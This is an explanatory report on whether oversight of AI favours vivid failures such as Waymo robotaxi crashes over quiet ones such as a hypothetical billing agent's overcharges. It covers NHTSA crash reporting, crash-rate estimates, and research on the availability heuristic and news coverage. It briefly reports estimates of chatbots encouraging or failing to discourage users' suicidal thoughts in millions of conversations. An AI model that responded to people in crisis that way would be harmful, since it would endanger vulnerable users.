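# Salience bias in AI oversight: robotaxi crashes and the quiet failures of AI agents

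## What does it mean to say that oversight follows the visible failure?

Salience bias is the tendency to give an event more weight in a decision than its expected harm and its value as evidence justify, because it is striking. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), some people suspect that regulators, journalists and AI companies spend their effort on failures that everyone can see and neglect those that raise no alarm. The standard example of a visible failure is a self-driving taxi crash. This suspicion is still a hypothesis, because crashes may deserve much of the attention they get, and nobody has a full count of the quieter failures for comparison.

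On January 23, 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl at 17 mph or less near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo told federal regulators the same day, and they opened an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

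In a hypothetical but plausible case, a utility company hands its billing to an AI agent, which misapplies a tariff rule and adds $1.50 a month to 8,000 accounts. Nobody is hurt, and few customers check that line of the bill. The error continues for eleven months, until an auditor happens to sample some of the affected accounts. By then customers have overpaid $132,000, but no regulator investigates.

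### Terms

A robotaxi is a passenger vehicle for hire that drives itself within a set area, with no human driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task. The standards body SAE International defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Robotaxis are Level 4, which means the system does all the driving and handles its own failures, but only in certain places and conditions. Driver assistance in private cars is mostly Level 2 or lower, where a person must keep watching the road. A crash of such a car is not a robotaxi crash, even if the headlines are similar. Level 4 services run in a limited number of cities, including Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

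An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools (files, code, email, web, payments) to complete a task with limited supervision. Where a chatbot might tell a customer the wrong balance, an agent can post the wrong balance to the ledger, so that every later calculation starts from the wrong figure.

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm, and a near miss is one in which harm was possible but did not occur. In one near miss, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hit, and five other vehicles passed the same bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Databases define "incident" differently, which makes their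 counts hard to compare. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, note that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news articles, includes "near harm" among its incidents, while the OECD's monitor files potential harms separately as hazards.

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, tasks run or conversations held. It is the denominator of any rate, and without it a rising count means little, because the rate may be falling. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimate that the conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The count grew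 by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The estimates rely heavily on figures that OpenAI published about its own product, and Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence in them as medium.

### Who oversees what

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle. It sets federal safety standards, investigates suspected defects and can order a recall when it finds a defect or an unreasonable risk to safety. Its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. Since 2021 its Standing General Order has required companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving. A report under that order prompted the Santa Monica investigation.

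The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also investigated, but it has no power to regulate. It determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, which nobody has to adopt. By 2016, about 82% of its recommendations had led to improvements that the board found acceptable, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*. The board deliberately does not consider costs and benefits when it drafts recommendations.

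In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars. Under its 2018 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it rarely did either, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The new rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), let it limit a fleet's size, location, speed or operation in bad weather. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The California Public Utilities Commission sets separate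 requirements for robotaxi companies, which the new DMV rules do not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

AI agents have no such set of overseers, only a patchwork of reporting duties, which Mengesha and colleagues surveyed as of May 2026. The EU's AI Act contains a duty to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems to national authorities, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers report to the EU AI Office. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of leading developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control. The survey found no other jurisdiction with a duty to report AI incidents as such. The billing error would most likely fall outside all of these duties. A consumer-protection agency, a utility commission or a court might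 well look into the overcharge, but might never ask whether an agent or a clerk caused it.

### Four properties that tend to blur together

The collision was physical and sudden, it had one identifiable victim, and people noticed it at once. The billing error was digital and gradual, it spread small losses over thousands of people, and people discovered it late. The two cases differ on all four properties, but many other cases don't fit this pattern, so "robotaxi" is not a reliable shorthand for a loud failure, nor "agent" for a quiet one.

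Robotaxis can fail quietly too. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, it had become common for the cars to stop in a traffic lane and be unable to continue, yet the California DMV learned of these stops only from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transportation authority had warned in 2023 that the recorded stops were probably a fraction of the total, since many happened late at night when few people were around. After a single reported school bus violation in Atlanta in September 2025, NHTSA reasoned that earlier violations were likely because Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to The Independent's *Waymo under investigation after report self-driving taxis didn't stop for school bus*.

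Digital failures can be highly visible too. Mengesha and colleagues sorted failures by how likely they were to enter a public database, and put a shocking chatbot output that goes viral in the same top class as a fatal self-driving crash. At the bottom they put a hypothetical credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

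| Failure | Physical or digital | Onset | Who bears it | When noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica collision | Physical | Sudden | One child | At once |
| Robotaxi stalled in a lane at night | Physical | Sudden | Other road users, mostly through delay | Often late by the regulator, or never |
| Chatbot output that goes viral | Digital | Sudden | Often one user | At once |
| Billing agent's overcharge | Digital | Gradual | 8,000 customers | After eleven months |
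| Biased credit scoring by postcode | Digital | Gradual | Many borrowers | Perhaps never |

The remedy depends on which property is responsible. If the problem is late detection, better monitoring should help. But if people care less about losses spread thinly over many accounts, a prompt and accurate report of the billing error would still draw little interest.

### Attention per unit of harm

We can test the claim by comparing the ratio A/H between kinds of failure, where A is the attention one kind receives over some period and H is the harm it does in that period. Attention could mean news stories, investigators' hours or enforcement actions. Harm could mean injuries or money, and putting a child's minor injury on the same scale as $132,000 of overcharges requires a value judgement. H should be expected harm, averaged over how things could have gone. Behaviour that led to a minor injury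 on one morning might cause a death on another, so a regulator who looks only at the actual injury will underestimate the harm.

For agents, both attention (A) and harm (H) are hard to measure, and the errors bias A/H in opposite directions. Undetected harm is missing from H, which makes A/H look higher than it is and hides neglect. But much of the attention to agents takes place inside companies, as code review, reconciliation of accounts and internal audit, and leaves no public trace. Anyone who counts only headlines and enforcement actions will underestimate A and may find neglect where there is a fair amount of care.

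Even if these problems were solved and A/H turned out to be far higher for robotaxi crashes, that alone would not establish bias, because the condition for allocating attention well does not include A/H. An overseer who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should send each additional hour to wherever it prevents most. If attention is finely divisible, the best allocation is the one where marginal returns are equal, so that one more hour on crashes prevents as much harm as one more hour on quiet agent failures.

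For example, an imaginary office has ten inspector-months to divide between robotaxi crashes and agent errors. Without inspection, the crashes would do 100 units of harm and the agent errors 400. Each of the first six months spent on robotaxis prevents 10 units, because the faults are easy to find and one correction applies to every car. Each additional month on robotaxis prevents 1 unit. Each month spent on agent errors prevents 3 units, because inspectors must first find the errors.

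| Months on robotaxis / on agents | A/H, robotaxis | A/H, agents | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 / 8 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 20 + 24 = 44 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 60 + 12 = 72 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 62 + 6 = 68 |

The best split gives the smaller harm six times as much attention per unit. Dividing the months in proportion to harm prevents the least harm of the three splits, though it looks fair. The bottom row does show a bias toward robotaxis, because moving two months to agent errors would prevent four more units of harm. But nobody could tell that from the ratios without knowing how much harm each month prevents.

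Good oversight also distorts the measurement, because the more robotaxi harm inspectors prevent, the more their priorities seem to favor robotaxis. After the office chooses the 6/4 split, 40 units of robotaxi harm and 388 units of agent harm remain. An outsider who divides attention by the remaining harm gets 0.15 for robotaxis and about 0.01 for agents, a ratio of roughly fifteen to one.

There is some reason to think robotaxi failures are easy to prevent, because a software correction can go to every affected car. NHTSA put the number of Waymo vehicles with the system involved in Santa Monica at 3,067. But a correction may not solve the problem. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 over their behaviour around school buses, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations came after the company said the fix was fully in place, according to The Straits Times'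 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. It is also not safe to assume that agent errors are hard to prevent, since the first month of checking may be the most productive where nobody has checked before.

The claim raises three questions that need separate answers: whether attention to robotaxi crashes is disproportionate, whether it displaces other work, and whether the neglected harms are larger.

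As in the example above, attention to crashes is disproportionate if the latest hours spent on them prevent less harm than they would elsewhere, which headline counts cannot establish. Attention to crashes can displace attention to agents only where both draw on the same budget. NHTSA's mandate is motor vehicles, so its investigators could not audit a billing agent. Robotaxi investigations could still take time from other vehicles, and that time is short: the agency reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). Legislators, editors and safety teams at AI laboratories have more freedom to choose between crashes and agents, so any displacement between the two would have to show up in their choices.

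The relative size of the harms is a question of measurement, and for some kinds of failure it may be unanswerable. Mengesha and colleagues treat that as a legitimate finding, and they give no estimate when experts' plausible estimates of a harm span more than two orders of magnitude.

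## Why do sudden, vivid events draw more attention than slow ones?

Few people know how often a danger causes harm, so they judge how common it is by how easily examples come to mind. Psychologists call this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. But a dramatic event is easy to remember even if it is rare, and journalists, campaigners and politicians have reasons to dwell on it.

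### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five appear more often as the third letter. But words are easier to think of by their first letter, and 105 people chose the first letter for most of the consonants.

In another of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names, of which 19 belonged to famous people of one sex and 20 to less famous people of the other. One group wrote down the names they could remember, and recalled on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. A second group, of 99 people, judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

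Tversky and Kahneman's experiments involved letters and celebrities rather than deaths and injuries. For accidents, they offered only an illustration, that seeing an overturned car makes a crash seem more likely for a while. They also thought that relying on memory could lead people to underestimate a danger. They quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who observed in 1962 that people managing flood plains seemed to worry only about losses up to the size of recent floods. If that is right, a disaster unlike any that people remember will get too little attention, however bad it could be.

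Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes and compared the answers with official statistics. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. That alone is weak evidence about vividness, since anyone who guessed similar numbers for every cause would make the same error. But people also tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and to underestimate quieter ones, such as diabetes and stroke. Kuran and Sunstein, summarising the research in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), similarly report that people underestimate heart disease, strokes and asthma, which get little publicity, and greatly overestimate accidents, which get a lot.

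People's fear of a hazard depends on more than the expected number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic had people rate dozens of hazards on a list of qualities, and in *Perception of Risk* (1987) he described two clusters of these qualities. One, which he called dread, is the feeling that a hazard is beyond people's control, could kill many at once, and puts some people at risk for the benefit of others. The other, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible or poorly understood. Dread predicted ordinary people's ratings of risk better than unfamiliarity did, while experts' ratings followed the death statistics more closely.

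Slow harms can also frighten people. Slovic found that delayed effects group with unfamiliarity in how people perceive risk, so a chemical that might cause cancer in twenty years can frighten people more than a ladder. But Kuran and Sunstein note that people worry less about a risk when they cannot identify its victims, which may be impossible when harm builds up gradually across a population.

### What gets on the news

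Newspapers have a similar slant. Combs and Slovic, in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death* (1979), compared coverage in two American newspapers with death statistics. Both papers reported heavily on homicides, accidents and natural disasters and gave little space to most diseases, which killed far more people. The causes the papers overplayed tended to be the ones people overestimated. Newspapers may mislead their readers, or they may print what readers already find interesting.

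Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied how 466 news sources in 123 countries have covered disasters abroad since 2016. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew more coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. But coverage was also strongly related to the number of deaths, so editors respond to how much harm a disaster does as well as how dramatic it is.

This matters for policy because officials respond to the news. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The American television networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people. The US ambassador soon declared that storm a disaster, which brought relief.

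Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) tell this story in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* to introduce a test. Comparing disasters that made the news with disasters that did not would be misleading, because the worst ones attract both coverage and aid. So they looked at what else was competing for airtime, such as the Olympic Games, which do not affect the severity of a flood in another country. If disasters during the Games receive less relief than similar disasters at other times, the likely reason is that the networks had less room to cover them.

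The study covers 5,212 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. About 12% appeared on the networks' evening news, and 19% received relief from the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance. After allowing for differences between countries, years, months and types of disaster, Eisensee and Strömberg found that a disaster's chance of coverage fell by about 5 percentage points during the Olympics, and its chance of relief by about 6. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster during the Olympics had to kill about three times as many people as one on an ordinary day.

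They also measured how crowded the news was by how many minutes broadcasts gave to their top three stories. An extra 2.4 minutes, averaged over the 40 days after a disaster, lowered the disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3.

The Olympics may distract officials as well as editors. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the four summer Games that had caused political disputes, and the fall in relief was just as large. They also tested the World Series, which gets much less airtime than the Olympics. The estimates were similar in size but too imprecise to rule out chance.

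The effect of news coverage depends on the disaster, since some were certain to receive relief and others never would. Among those that made the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 percentage points, although the true effect could be as low as 18 points. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. They measured only whether a disaster received relief, not how much. A declaration at first released no more than $25,000, though more could follow.

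Their figures for different types of disaster show the gap between sudden and slow events:

| Type of disaster | Average deaths | Share on the news | Share receiving relief | Deaths needed to match the coverage of one volcano death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 853 | 30% | 27% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | 33% | 21% | 2 |
| Storm | 646 | 14% | 17% | 280 |
| Flood | 170 | 9% | 22% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 249 | 2% | 12% | 1,696 |
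| Drought | 18,657 | 4% | 30% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | 3% | 13% | 38,920 |

Eisensee and Strömberg write in their introduction that a drought must kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that kills one. In their results, the figure is 2,395 for droughts and 38,920 for food shortages, so they seem to have mislabeled the food shortage figure in the introduction.

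Even the correct figure for food shortages is uncertain. In their estimates, a tenfold rise in deaths adds about 14 percentage points to the chance of coverage, and a volcano's chance is 64 points higher than that of a food shortage with the same death toll. Closing that gap takes about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths, which gives a ratio close to 39,000. But the data contain only 38 food shortages, and 3% of 38 is a single event. Widening or narrowing the gap by 10 points, the standard error of the food-shortage estimate, would multiply or divide the ratio by about five. Taken literally, the ratio implies that a food shortage would have to kill 33 million people to have the same chance of coverage as an average volcanic disaster.

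The simple percentages are more convincing. The networks covered 33% of earthquakes and only 4% of droughts, although the average drought killed about twelve times as many people. Location mattered as well as speed. A disaster in Africa needed about 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe to have the same chance of coverage.

Yet droughts received relief more often than earthquakes did, perhaps because droughts killed more people. With better news coverage, they might have received it even more often. But officials clearly had other ways of learning about slow disasters, and the bias in the news was much larger than any bias in relief.

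### How alarm spreads

Most events drop out of the news within days, but some fears keep growing. Kuran and Sunstein proposed that this happens through an "availability cascade", in which people's expressions of alarm make a danger seem more plausible, which leads more people to express alarm.

Suppose a few residents say that a waste dump is giving people cancer. A neighbour who knows nothing about the dump assumes that they can't all be wrong, and believes them. Another neighbour has doubts but keeps quiet, because it looks callous to argue with the parents of sick children. A newcomer hears only alarm and joins in. Reporters arrive, and everyone has more examples to remember, so the danger seems more likely. A politician who visits could then lose votes by questioning the danger.

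It is often sensible to learn from others and to protect one's reputation. But when newcomers mistake silence for agreement, the group becomes more certain than its members' private information justifies. The same process can make people complacent about a serious danger, because those who are worried may stay quiet if everyone else seems relaxed. Two countries with the same evidence can therefore settle on very different views, as Kuran and Sunstein think France and the United States did over nuclear power.

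Some people start cascades on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs, and say their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both. Companies that want limits on damages publicise the most extravagant jury awards, and environmental groups publicise the worst accidents. Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Lois Gibbs, who lived near Love Canal, a former chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1978 she began going door to door with a petition. She told residents to report every symptom to doctors and officials, and her group later decided to take coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. The state agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter later ordered that about 700 more be relocated.

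In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had been working on such a law before the story broke, but Kuran and Sunstein think the publicity was crucial to its passage. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the cleanup.

Love Canal was a slow hazard. A chemical company had dumped the waste there between 1942 and 1953, and any harm to health would have been gradual and hard to trace. Campaigners made the danger vivid. So a slow hazard can get a great deal of attention if someone finds out about it and has the time and skill to campaign.

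Kuran and Sunstein think the attention was a mistake, because later studies by the state health department found no abnormal health trends among the residents. They say the same about the 1989 scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. An environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that Alar would give cancer to one in 4,200 of the preschool children exposed to it. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, but demand for apples had already collapsed by the time it announced the first figure. But the scientists David Rall and Philip Landrigan argued in 1998 that the case against Alar had rested on sound science.

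Their third case did begin with a sudden event. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 crashed, killing all 230 people aboard. Rumours of terrorism spread, and within 45 days of its creation a White House commission had proposed new security measures, expected to cost taxpayers about $400 million a year. There was no evidence that a bomb or a missile had caused the crash. Kuran and Sunstein argue that the measures may even have caused deaths, because they made flying more expensive and so led some travellers to go by road, which is more dangerous.

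These cases show how a cascade could work but not how often cascades mislead people, because Kuran and Sunstein picked cases that fit the theory. They admit in a footnote that opening with vivid stories exploits their readers' own reliance on availability. They also do not think cascades are always harmful. Campaigns can force a society to face problems it has long ignored, and their list of movements that grew this way includes the struggle for black civil rights.

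An event also has more effect when someone has a proposal ready. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied what he calls focusing events, which are sudden, rare, harmful events that the public and officials learn about at almost the same time. He found that earthquakes led Congress to discuss prevention more than hurricanes did. Earthquake scientists and engineers were organised and had policies to suggest, while there was no comparable group for hurricanes.

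### Is public fear a mistake?

Governments that act on misplaced public fears will save fewer lives. Kuran and Sunstein cite a 1987 EPA study in which Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, ahead of indoor air pollution and pesticides. They note that tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and argue that spending on diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for far less than the cost of Superfund, the federal program that cleans up hazardous waste sites.

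But people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths. Unlike a mountaineer, a family living beside a leaking dump didn't choose the risk and gets no enjoyment from it. Kuran and Sunstein accept this, writing that most people are not officials trying to maximise years of life, and that priorities should reflect informed public values as well as statistics. Slovic went further and argued that expert figures contain value judgements too. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a child's death counts for more than an old person's.

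Slovic also argued that a small accident can be important evidence. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but people took it as a sign that the industry did not understand its own technology as well as it had claimed. An event like that may deserve more attention than its death toll alone would justify, and giving it that attention is not salience bias as long as the event is informative.

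Much of the dispute is about whether people have the facts wrong or have different values. Suppose an industrial hazard kills 10 people a year who never agreed to the risk, and a dangerous sport kills 50 who did. Someone who thinks an imposed death is three times as bad should still worry more about the sport, because the 10 industrial deaths would count as only 30. If she worries more about the industrial hazard because she thinks it kills 100 people, she is mistaken, and learning the true figure should change her mind. If she knows the figure but thinks an imposed death is ten times as bad, her worry reflects a preference that more statistics will not refute.

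In practice, people's beliefs about a risk are hard to separate from their values, because publicity influences both. Kuran and Sunstein point out that people learn from one another whether a risk is controllable or tolerable. As remedies, they propose giving civil servants more protection from sudden public demands and creating a public database of scientific information about risks. The database would correct errors and leave people free to keep their preferences. Protecting officials is harder to defend, because it also shields them from people who understand the numbers and disagree about what matters.

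### Waiting for complaints

Politicians have their own reasons to act after something goes wrong. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared disaster spending with election returns in the United States. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of future damage, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). So a government can neglect prevention with little loss of support, then gain support by responding generously.

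Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz found a similar incentive in how legislators supervise government agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) argued that the US Congress preferred "fire alarm" oversight to "police patrol" oversight. On a patrol, legislators examine a sample of an agency's activities on their own initiative, looking for violations. Congress instead gave citizens and interest groups ways to learn what agencies were doing, to object and to seek a remedy, and it stepped in when somebody complained. The paper argued that critics who accused Congress of neglecting oversight were looking only for patrols.

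Fire alarms suit legislators better than patrols do. A patrol spends much of its time on agencies that have done nothing wrong, and no voter is grateful for that. It also inspects only a sample, so it may miss the violations that matter most to a legislator's supporters. With a fire alarm, other people do most of the searching and bear most of the cost. The legislator hears from someone with a grievance and can take credit for fixing it.

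McCubbins and Schwartz thought this could also serve the public. Laws often state their goals vaguely, and legislators can learn from complaints about problems they had not thought to look for. Legislators also have to do some work to set up a fire alarm, since people need access to information, a right to be heard and often a right to sue. A legislature that waits for complaints is therefore not necessarily lazy or biased.

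But the system depends on someone noticing the harm, working out who or what caused it, and thinking it worth the trouble to complain. If any of these steps fails, nobody complains. A hundred thousand people who each lose $10 have lost $1 million in total, but for most of them the time needed to complain is worth more than the $10. A company that loses the same $1 million will call its lawyers. Fire-alarm oversight therefore tends to favour organised people with large losses, even if legislators take every complaint equally seriously.

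The hardest part of responding to a slow harm can be noticing it. If an explosion at a chemical plant injures ten people, they complain that afternoon. A slow leak at another plant could harm the same number in a year without drawing any complaints. Suppose the leak adds ten cases a year of a disease that would strike 100 people in the city anyway. None of the 110 patients can tell whether the leak made them ill, so none has clear grounds for a complaint.

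Routine inspection might not find the leak quickly either. An inspector who tested the plant's pipes might find it in a day, but one who relied on disease statistics would need years. Chance alone makes the yearly count vary by about ten in either direction, so a year with 110 cases would look ordinary. After nine years, the leak would have made about 90 more people ill, three times the variation expected from chance over that period.

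## How often do robotaxis crash, and how much coverage do the crashes get?

Companies reported nearly twice as many crashes of automated vehicles to NHTSA in 2025 as in 2024, but the vehicles also drove roughly three times as far. To judge whether the crashes get too much coverage, we need to know how common and serious they are. Most of what researchers know about this in the United States comes from the crash reports that NHTSA requires under its Standing General Order.

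### What companies have to report

The order requires the manufacturers, developers and operators it names to report a crash if the automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The rule applies to Levels 3 to 5, so the records include test cars with a safety driver as well as robotaxis carrying passengers.

NHTSA's current order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as "involved" without touching anything if someone alleges that its braking or steering contributed to another vehicle's collision.

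Companies have five days to report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag, require a tow truck, or involve a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They report the rest monthly. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

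The amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025, raised the reporting threshold for minor crashes. When a crash damages only property, a company now has to report it only if the company expects more than $1,000 in damage, its vehicle hit something, or its vehicle was the only one involved. So if another car bumps a robotaxi and does $600 of damage, with no other serious consequence, no company has to report it to NHTSA, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting. Previously, two companies with a stake in the same vehicle both had to report its crashes, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

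The rules for Level 2 driver assistance are looser. Property damage alone never triggers a report, and since the amendment a tow-away doesn't either. The consumer group Consumer Reports criticised that change in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*. Manufacturers may also not know that a privately owned car has crashed unless the owner tells them, whereas automated vehicles tend to record and transmit far more data. Federal records can therefore include a dented robotaxi but miss a worse crash of a private car with driver assistance.

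A crash report doesn't establish fault. Companies must file one once they have notice of a crash, even if the notice is a news story or a customer's claim that they dispute. In many of the crashes, somebody else hit the automated vehicle. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles between 2021 and 2024. The automated vehicle ran into the one ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. A robotaxi that brakes too sharply could share the blame for being hit, though Jang found no sign of that in the data.

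The reports can also make the automated vehicle look better than it should, because its operator writes the description of the crash. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them, even though Jang had instructed the model to ignore fault and consider only the contact.

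The order also does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so NHTSA publishes crash counts but no crash rates. It covers only crashes, so a robotaxi that blocks a lane for an hour or drives past a stopped school bus is not counted unless a collision follows.

### How the count rose while the rate fell

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the missing mileage and worked out a rate:

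| | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 | Companies' reports to NHTSA |
| Miles driven (millions) | 57 | 187 | × 3.3 | Estimate |
| Incidents per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | × 0.58 | Incidents divided by miles |

(The reported 2025 rate is 5.4, presumably because it was calculated from unrounded mileage.) Most of the incidents damaged property and hurt nobody. Crashes nearly doubled while the crash rate fell by two-fifths, so a headline about either change would be accurate.

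The mileage for 2024 is the least reliable figure because it is estimated from running totals. An industry association has published totals of 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Mengesha and colleagues assumed steady growth between those dates, which gives 57 million miles for 2024.

There was no industry mileage total for the end of 2025, so the estimate is based on Waymo's mileage. Waymo announced that it had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, which suggests about 170 million by the end of December. There were two possible figures for Waymo's share of the industry: 49%, its share of miles in May 2025, and 68%, its share of crash reports. Using the average of the two gives roughly 300 million miles since the industry began, including 187 million in 2025.

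The choice of share affects how far the rate fell, but not whether it fell. A share of 68% would mean about 137 million miles in 2025 and a rate of 7.5, while a share of 49% would mean 234 million miles and a rate of 4.4. The rate would have stayed at 9.4 if the vehicles had driven only 108 million miles.

The 2025 amendment is a more awkward problem because it changed what counts as an incident halfway through the second year, and Mengesha and colleagues did not adjust for it. Some of the fall must come from minor bumps and duplicate reports that companies no longer had to file. At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 reports. To explain the whole fall, the amendment would have had to remove about 740 reports in six and a half months. That seems too many, given that companies filed 1,021 in all of 2025, but nobody has published a count of the missing reports.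 A better test would apply the new threshold to the old reports as well.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 91% probability that exposure rose while the rate fell. The estimate relies on their own rough guesses about how wrong each input might be, and it leaves out the amendment.

A lower crash rate also does little to reassure other road users, because robotaxis drove three times as many miles and the total number of crashes still rose. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full account would subtract the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, which requires knowing how often human drivers crash.

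### Comparisons with human drivers

Robotaxi and human crash rates are hard to compare because people do not report most of their minor crashes. A robotaxi company must report a $1,500 dent to the government, while two drivers who dent each other's bumpers may just drive off. Counts of human crashes usually come from police reports, so a fair comparison has to exclude every robotaxi crash that would not have reached the police.

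In a July 2026 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found that driverless Waymo cars were in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, as Jang reports. They judged that only about 22% of the driverless crashes they examined were, or might have been, serious enough for a police report. Comparing all robotaxi crashes with only police-reported human crashes would therefore overstate the robotaxis' relative crash rate by a factor of more than four.

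Waymo's own researchers have reported similar results. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million miles of Waymo driving with human benchmarks from earlier research. Crashes with a reported injury were 80% less frequent than the benchmark, and police-reported crashes were 55% less frequent. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, with the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Because these researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, the IIHS result is valuable as an outside check.

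All of these studies need mileage data, which few operators publish, so the good results are about Waymo. They provide little evidence about the safety of other companies' robotaxis, and a new operator should not get credit for them.

Jang's study avoids the problem by comparing the share of crashes of each type. This requires no mileage data, so the study can include every company that files reports. For human drivers, Jang used the Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of police-reported crashes, and included only crashes in conditions like those in which automated vehicles operate.

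Two differences between robotaxi and human crashes appeared under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of robotaxi crashes, between 23% and 46% of their share among human crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the robotaxi share was between 19% and 56% of the human share.

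The IIHS result suggests that Waymo's robotaxis have fewer left-turn crashes per mile than human drivers. The smaller share alone doesn't show this, because a fleet with many crashes of other kinds would also have a small share of left-turn crashes. But if robotaxis have 32% as many crashes per mile as human drivers, and left-turn crashes make up half the usual share, robotaxis have 16% as many left-turn crashes per mile.

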